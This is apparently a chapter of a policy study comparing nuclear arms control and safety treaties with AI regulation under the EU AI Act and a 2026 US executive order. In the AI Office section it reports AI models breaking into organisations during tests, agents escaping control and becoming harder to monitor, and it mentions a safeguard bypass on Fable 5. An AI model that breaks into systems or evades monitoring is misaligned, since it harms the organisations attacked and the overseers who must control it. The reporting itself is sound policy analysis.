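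Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before they could trust the inspectors. But a better timetable would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, including conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945.

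### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite approach, "Atoms for Peace," in December 1953. Countries would receive nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use if they promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and to check that they stayed peaceful, two tasks that Congress later separated in the United States.

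The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five undertake not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons.

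Every member also promises to negotiate "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, the part of the bargain that matters most to countries without nuclear weapons. The promise has no deadline, and nobody verifies whether members keep it.

The NPT's record is still better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. The cost of building a bomb also helped limit the spread, as did American military alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want one.

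### How inspectors check

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record what moves. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

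Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material soon enough for other countries to react. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that this is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg) or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

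The basic sum is the one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an ordinary power station the items are fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one. It is much harder at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because every measurement has some error. Suppose that such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and that its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of catching a real loss, the smallest loss they can reliably detect is about 3.3 standard errors:

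3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances would reduce the standard error to about 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size, so inspectors also depend on cameras, seals and frequent visits to show that nobody has moved anything.

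Detection may also come too late. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's principle that detection should take about as long as turning nuclear material into a weapon. The agency's goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA 2025). But the IAEA estimates that a country that already had the material in metal form and a tested design might need only 7 to 10 days to make a weapon.

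The original safeguards dealt mainly with what governments had declared. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s, running a secret enrichment programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. The programme's scale became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which governments also declare uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples of dust, soil and water to look for undeclared activities.

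The Additional Protocol is voluntary. A country can refuse it and remain an NPT member in good standing, which limits what the IAEA can conclude. The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, told the IAEA's board that 75 countries had a "broader conclusion", meaning that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had accepted the protocol. For most others, it can vouch only for the material they declared. In 2024 it could draw no conclusion for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Those states have little or no declared nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement that exempts them from most checks.

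The IAEA cannot close a plant or fine a government. Its governing board can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them, and these members are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but within months chemical analysis of inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

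North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It froze its plutonium programme in 1994 under a deal with the United States. When that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice. The treaty requires three months' notice, and Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the withdrawal illegal. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test and 14 years after inspectors had given warning.

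In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium at places the government had not declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work has always been peaceful. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. A second war began in February 2026.

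The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, as The Times of Israel reports in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. It expected little to follow, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. By then inspectors had lost sight of the material that worried them most. Before the first attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly

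440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

or more than ten significant quantities. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had not seen the stockpile for 17 months, against a goal of one. Since the first war they had visited only the Bushehr power station, JNS adds in *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), and had never inspected a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan.

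Iran replies that nobody can carry out normal inspections under bombardment, and that two nuclear-armed states attacked plants that were under IAEA safeguards. This is partly an excuse, since Iran had already failed to explain the traces before the attacks. But it points to a weakness in the bargain, because a government that tells inspectors where its plants are also gives potential attackers useful information, and will be less willing to disclose them if inspection does not protect it.

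### Treaties on plant safety

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. The convention requires a country that has an accident to immediately tell the IAEA, and any country the radiation may reach, what happened and when.

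The duty to notify applies only if the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The country where the release happened makes that judgement, much as OpenAI decides which of its incidents to investigate. Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government notified anybody. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to harm health, so Russia may not have broken the convention even if the scientists were right.

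The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, deals with preventing accidents at civil nuclear power plants. Each member must have safety laws, a licensing system, emergency plans, and a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. It must also improve unsafe plants, or close them if it cannot. Every three years it reports on how it meets these duties. The other members send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting in Vienna, where the debates are confidential. The other members cannot inspect its plants, impose a penalty or order a shutdown.

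There is little evidence that these reviews change what reluctant governments do. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it stayed there through the four review meetings before the Fukushima accident. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed eight old Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009, but they did so because the European Union made it a condition of membership. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment under which new plants would have to be designed to prevent lasting contamination of land, and old ones improved towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

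The best defence of the convention is that nearly every country with nuclear power joined it, including Russia, China and India. Penalties would probably have kept out some of the governments whose plants most worried their neighbours. Regulators also learn from one another's reports, although it is hard to show which improvements they would have made anyway.

### What made verification possible, and how long it took

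The physical properties of nuclear material have made inspection easier. Barnard and colleagues noted in 1946 that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron. It comes from uranium, which is found in high concentrations in only a few kinds of place, and turning uranium into bomb material takes large plants. The material is radioactive, so instruments can identify it, and a speck of dust can reveal what a plant has been doing. Plutonium is also easier to track because a given kilogram can be in only one place at a time.

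The consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection, since cameras, seals and better instruments now do much of the work they expected to require 300 people. They were closer to the truth about the problem of rivalry, which the NPT avoided by leaving the five main rivals largely uninspected. As a result, most inspections take place in countries that were not trying to build a bomb.

Frontier AI has some of the same physical advantages. Training needs large data centres and advanced chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* finds that many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium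 needed for a bomb has hardly changed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology is already in use throughout the economy, so controls would disrupt more of the economy than nuclear controls. By counting chips, inspectors could learn who was able to train a dangerous model but not whether a particular model was safe, just as the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material does not establish whether a reactor is safe.

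| Date | Step | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Baruch presents his plan | 10 months |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes Atoms for Peace | 8 years |
| July 1957 | The IAEA comes into being | 12 years |
| July 1968 | Governments begin to sign the NPT | 23 years |
| March 1970 | The NPT takes effect | 25 years |
| October 1986 | The early-notification convention takes effect | 41 years |
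| October 1996 | The Convention on Nuclear Safety takes effect | 51 years |
| May 1997 | The IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol | 52 years |

Four more countries tested nuclear weapons between the Baruch Plan and the NPT. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* attributes the eventual cooperation partly to a series of near-misses, of which the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was surely the most important. Iraq and Chernobyl prompted later steps. The early-notification convention shows that governments can agree within months of a shock, but it required them only to share information. They took far longer to agree to let foreign inspectors into their plants.

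### Boards, vetoes and parliaments

Democratic control is weak in this system, partly because its members have unequal rights. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civil plants the IAEA may inspect, and can withdraw material from its checks. Any one of them can block an amendment to the NPT. A citizen of Brazil or Indonesia is exposed to the risk of nuclear war but has no say, even through an elected government, over the weapons that create it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

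The IAEA's board has 35 members, all representing governments. The outgoing board picks 13 countries for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all the agency's member states elects the other 22. The board gives smaller countries a share of power that they lack in the Security Council. But it voted on Iran behind closed doors, and the public learned the count from anonymous diplomats.

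National parliaments are most involved at the start, when they decide whether to approve a treaty. The US Senate approved the NPT in 1969 by 83 votes to 15. Legislatures then pass the laws and budgets needed to carry out the treaty, but inspectors report their findings to governments, and the detailed reports on individual countries are often confidential. A legislator who wanted to question the findings would usually have to rely on a minister or a leak for information.

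On 25 June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and in March 2026 a member introduced a bill to leave the NPT. The parliament is a poor example of democratic oversight, because an unelected council vets its candidates and can veto its laws, but the legal question would be the same for any parliament. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, answered that a national law cannot create obligations for the agency and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). He must be right, because an agreement that one country's legislature could suspend would give the others no assurance. Voters gain some control over dangers from abroad but can no longer change the rule at home as they would change a statute, although they can still elect a government that will leave the treaty.

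Parliaments have more freedom over plant safety because the treaties leave most decisions to each country. After Fukushima, the Japanese parliament appointed its own commission of inquiry. The commission had the power to demand documents, and it questioned the former prime minister in public. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. In June 2012, shortly before the commission reported, parliament passed a law taking nuclear regulation away from the industry ministry.

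## The European Union's AI Act: a law that delegates its details

The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves each government to supervise its own plants, but the European Union has gone further with AI. Since 2 August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to fine the developer of a frontier model or order the model off the market in all 27 member states. An elected parliament voted for those powers but left most of the details to others, including employees of the companies concerned.

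The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council, where national governments vote, followed in May. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with codes of conduct that companies would apply to themselves. The negotiators settled on a few short legal duties and left the details to a code of practice, partly to keep up with the technology and partly to reach a deal.

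### What the act requires

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer of a designated or presumed model must:

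- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would be about $138 million, compared with the $1 million that California can demand for breaking a safety framework.

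Developers do not need permission to release a model under the act. In this respect, the act is closer to the American drug law of 1906 than to the 1962 law, although developers must keep evidence ready and give it to the Commission on request.

### One duty, from the statute to the company

The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is vague, because the article that imposes it does not list the risks or state how much risk may remain. The legislators told the Commission's AI Office to encourage the drafting of a code of practice, and they let developers rely on the code to show that they comply.

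The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment on three drafts. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (summarised in Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission and the member states then confirmed that the code was adequate.

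The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes a safety framework that defines measurable levels of each risk and explains which levels it considers acceptable and why. It gives the AI Office this framework and, around the time of release, a report on the model. Outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified testers and found none. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm; for example, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days.

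| Step | What it settles | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risk | Parliament and Council |
| Code of Practice, July 2025 | Which risks to examine, and by what procedure | 13 experts chosen by the AI Office, after comments from industry and others |
| Approval of the code, August 2025 | Whether following it is an adequate way to comply | The Commission and member states |
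| Safety framework | How much risk is acceptable, and which tests and safeguards to use | The developer |
| Supervision, since August 2026 | Whether the developer's choices satisfy the act | The AI Office, subject to the EU's courts |

A developer that signs the code can no longer drop one of the four compulsory risks because it finds that risk less important. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion a few months before it signed, and the code makes harmful manipulation one of the four. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation two months after the code appeared, perhaps because of the code, though Google could have had other reasons.

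Who decides how much risk is acceptable has barely changed. OpenAI's chief executive still accepts the risk that remains, judged against levels the company sets itself. The AI Office can object that a level is too lax, but neither the act nor the code contains a figure to compare it with.

### Who shaped the code, and who signed it

The code's third draft, of March 2025, moved several risks to fundamental rights and democracy onto an optional list. Legislators who had negotiated the act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that narrowing the law like this was "undemocratic". They had a strong case, since the act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. The final code partly met their objection by requiring signatories to look for such risks when they draw up their list, but only the four risks the code names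 automatically go through the full procedure.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that April about access to the chairs. Model developers had their own workshops with them, while most other participants had only large online meetings and written comments. The Commission says the code was ["developed by independent experts"], and repeats this in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Independent experts did write the code, but that does not quite answer a complaint about who had access to them. The chairs needed to learn from developers what was feasible, but they could have given critics the same private sessions.

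Industry also complained that the code was too strict. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Most other large Western developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

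Meta must comply with the act even though it refused to sign. It has to show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. A signatory knows in advance roughly what the AI Office will ask for, which is a decent reason to sign.

### The AI Office since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and says it still prefers to start with them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found this supervision "very cooperative". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory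 Powers* gives 29 August. It adds that more than 30 companies had to supply detailed summaries of their training data, which they had not published, and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

By then the attack on Hugging Face was public, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain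 under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews.

The Commission asked the companies more questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

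In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported EU plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but a developer can release another generation of models in that time.

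The Commission may also lose on the law. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin cites lawyers who think this exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of the duty partly supports them, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it sells. But those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the act has the same gap as a drug-style law that required approval only before sale.

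The AI Office can make only limited use of even its clear powers without staff. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps make up for the shortage. It can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

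Ordinary citizens can do little to help enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Help Net Security notes that the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes these duties. Employees and contractors can report in confidence, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. A hospital attacked by such a model would have to write to the AI Office informally or go to the press. Without formal complaints from the people harmed, a legislature loses one of its easier checks on an agency.

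The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which both promotes and regulates European AI. The American government separated those tasks for nuclear power in 1974. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot remove Virkkunen or the head of the AI Office individually. Parliament is more likely to use hearings and the budget.

### Harmonised standards and the bodies that write them

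The act delegates even more in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Their developers must reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". Private standards bodies have the job of turning phrases like this into technical requirements.

The Commission gave that job to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The national bodies send experts to a joint committee on AI. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and about a tenth from civil society. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part at European level but have no vote.

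A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat its product as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets the developer avoid an outside assessment. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow one must prove that its own approach meets the law's requirements, so most companies follow them. A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code of Practice for frontier models too.

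In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. The case, *James Elliott Construction*, concerned defective stone under a Dublin youth centre. The standards bodies still sold these texts and claimed copyright in them. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the court ruled for the campaigners because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling gave them access on request, but it did not require anyone to publish every standard free of charge, nor did it give the public a seat on the committees that write them.

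Parliament has little control over the content of the standards. It can object that a standard falls short of the law, but the Commission decides whether the objection is right. The Commission can also write its own specifications if standards are late or inadequate.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. That October, CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. This may have saved months, but it gave up the broad consensus that is supposed to justify leaving the work to such bodies.

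### The digital omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act. Regnier replied that there would be "no stop the clock". Four months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

The proposal would have tied the new start date to the readiness of the standards, with a final deadline in case they were never ready. This would have given private committees some influence over when a public law began. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI built into regulated products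 start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The omnibus made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to inspect premises when it does so. Other changes helped industry. AI in machinery now has to meet only machinery safety rules, an exemption that Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) calls a sticking point in the negotiations. The omnibus did not change the duties on frontier models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

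In March 2026 the European Parliament backed its opening position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In June it approved the final text by a smaller margin, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted the text on 29 June at a meeting of employment, health and consumer ministers (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

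Critics of the delay can fairly say that the industry got much of what it asked for. But the change took eight months and required a published proposal and recorded votes in Parliament, so voters who dislike it can at least look up how their MEPs voted. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause training by publishing a new policy.

### Keeping pace, or handing the rules back?

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo defend leaving technical rules to private bodies. They argue that open standards processes draw on the people who know the technology best, adapt faster than regulation and work across borders. They admit that industry can capture these bodies and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but think better design can manage both. They also warn against comparing standards with an ideal regulator that does not exist. They prefer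 voluntary standards, like those behind the internet, so Europe's harmonised standards only partly test their model.

The EU's record on speed is mixed. The committee on high-risk systems missed its two-year deadline, while the Commission's proposal for the whole act became law in a little over three years. The Code of Practice took about ten months. Its drafters had a narrower task and a small group in charge, and the Commission could impose its own rules if they failed. These conditions probably explain the difference in speed better than whether the drafters were public or private.

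The code also added useful details that legislators might not have managed to write into the law in 2024. The act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them, and the firm commitment to use outside testers comes from the code. Virkkunen nevertheless told ECO that the act itself obliges developers to use outside testers. The regulator now expects, as a matter of law, something that independent experts wrote into a voluntary document, which is how defenders of delegation hope it will work.

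The opposite reading fits the high-risk standards better, since companies supply many of the members of the committee that decides what "acceptable" means and then benefit from the presumption of conformity. It also fits the last step for frontier models, where the developer sets its own level of acceptable risk. Even there, the act improves on a voluntary commitment because it imposes terms that no signatory of the White House accord accepted. The developer must write down its choice, defend it to an authority that can demand the evidence, and risk a fine or a recall if the defence fails.

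Parliament could take back the choice of how much risk is acceptable without writing the technical rules itself. Under the act, either Parliament or the Council can already block a Commission change to the compute threshold by objecting within three months. Neither can veto the risk levels that developers set under the code, although those levels matter more to the people exposed to the risk than the number of operations in a training run.

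## The United States in 2026: government control of AI releases without a statute

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but in 2026 the American government began to decide when the public could use some frontier models and which organisations could have them early. It relied on an executive order, a private letter from the commerce secretary and rules that it will not publish. Developers lost some of their power over releases to the president's officials, while members of Congress could only ask questions afterwards.

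### Executive Order 14409

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off a first signing of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. According to the Hoover Institution, the order he signed on 2 June 2026 was a scaled-back version of an earlier draft.

The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary framework. The test would measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model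 was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early. The government's access would come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it will be covered under a secret test. The test would also apparently miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers might decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that the order came with no new money.

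Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One bars using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Under the other, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a 30-day review took 60 days.

The Commerce Department already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under agreements that date from the Biden administration, Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results, but CAISI published assessments of models. In the week after Trump signed the order, officials told it to stop publishing them, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down an announcement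 that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The public lost its main official source on what frontier models could do while the government was taking more control of them.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them repair their own systems. Officials approved a list of 111 recipients, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials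 suspected of links with China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

- **9 June.** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
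- **11 June.** Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has found a way around some of the safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they send him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.
- **12 June, 1 p.m.** Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.** A letter arrives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needs a licence before any foreign national may use either model, in any country, and this includes its own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it has switched both models off for everyone.
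- **14–16 June.** Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington. The talks end without a deal, and Bloomberg publishes the letter.
- **26 June.** The Commerce Department lets a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with [Anthropic's own foreign staff], as Tech Policy Press reports.
- **30 June.** Lutnick lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.

The two sides disagree about the 90 minutes. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while Anthropic's side describes a sudden ultimatum with no details of the threat. Neither side has published a record that settles this. By Anthropic's timeline, the deadline passed almost three hours before the letter that gave the demand legal force.

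### Was the shutdown justified?

David Sacks gave the government's reasons on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Another official told Axios that no rival model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration until the government's defences were ready.

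Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the software flaws it revealed minor and already known. The company wrote that nobody had found a way to remove the safeguards wholesale and that no developer could make a model that resists every bypass attempt. It argued that withdrawing models for flaws of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including some from OpenAI and a Chinese developer, and reported that they could find the same software flaws.

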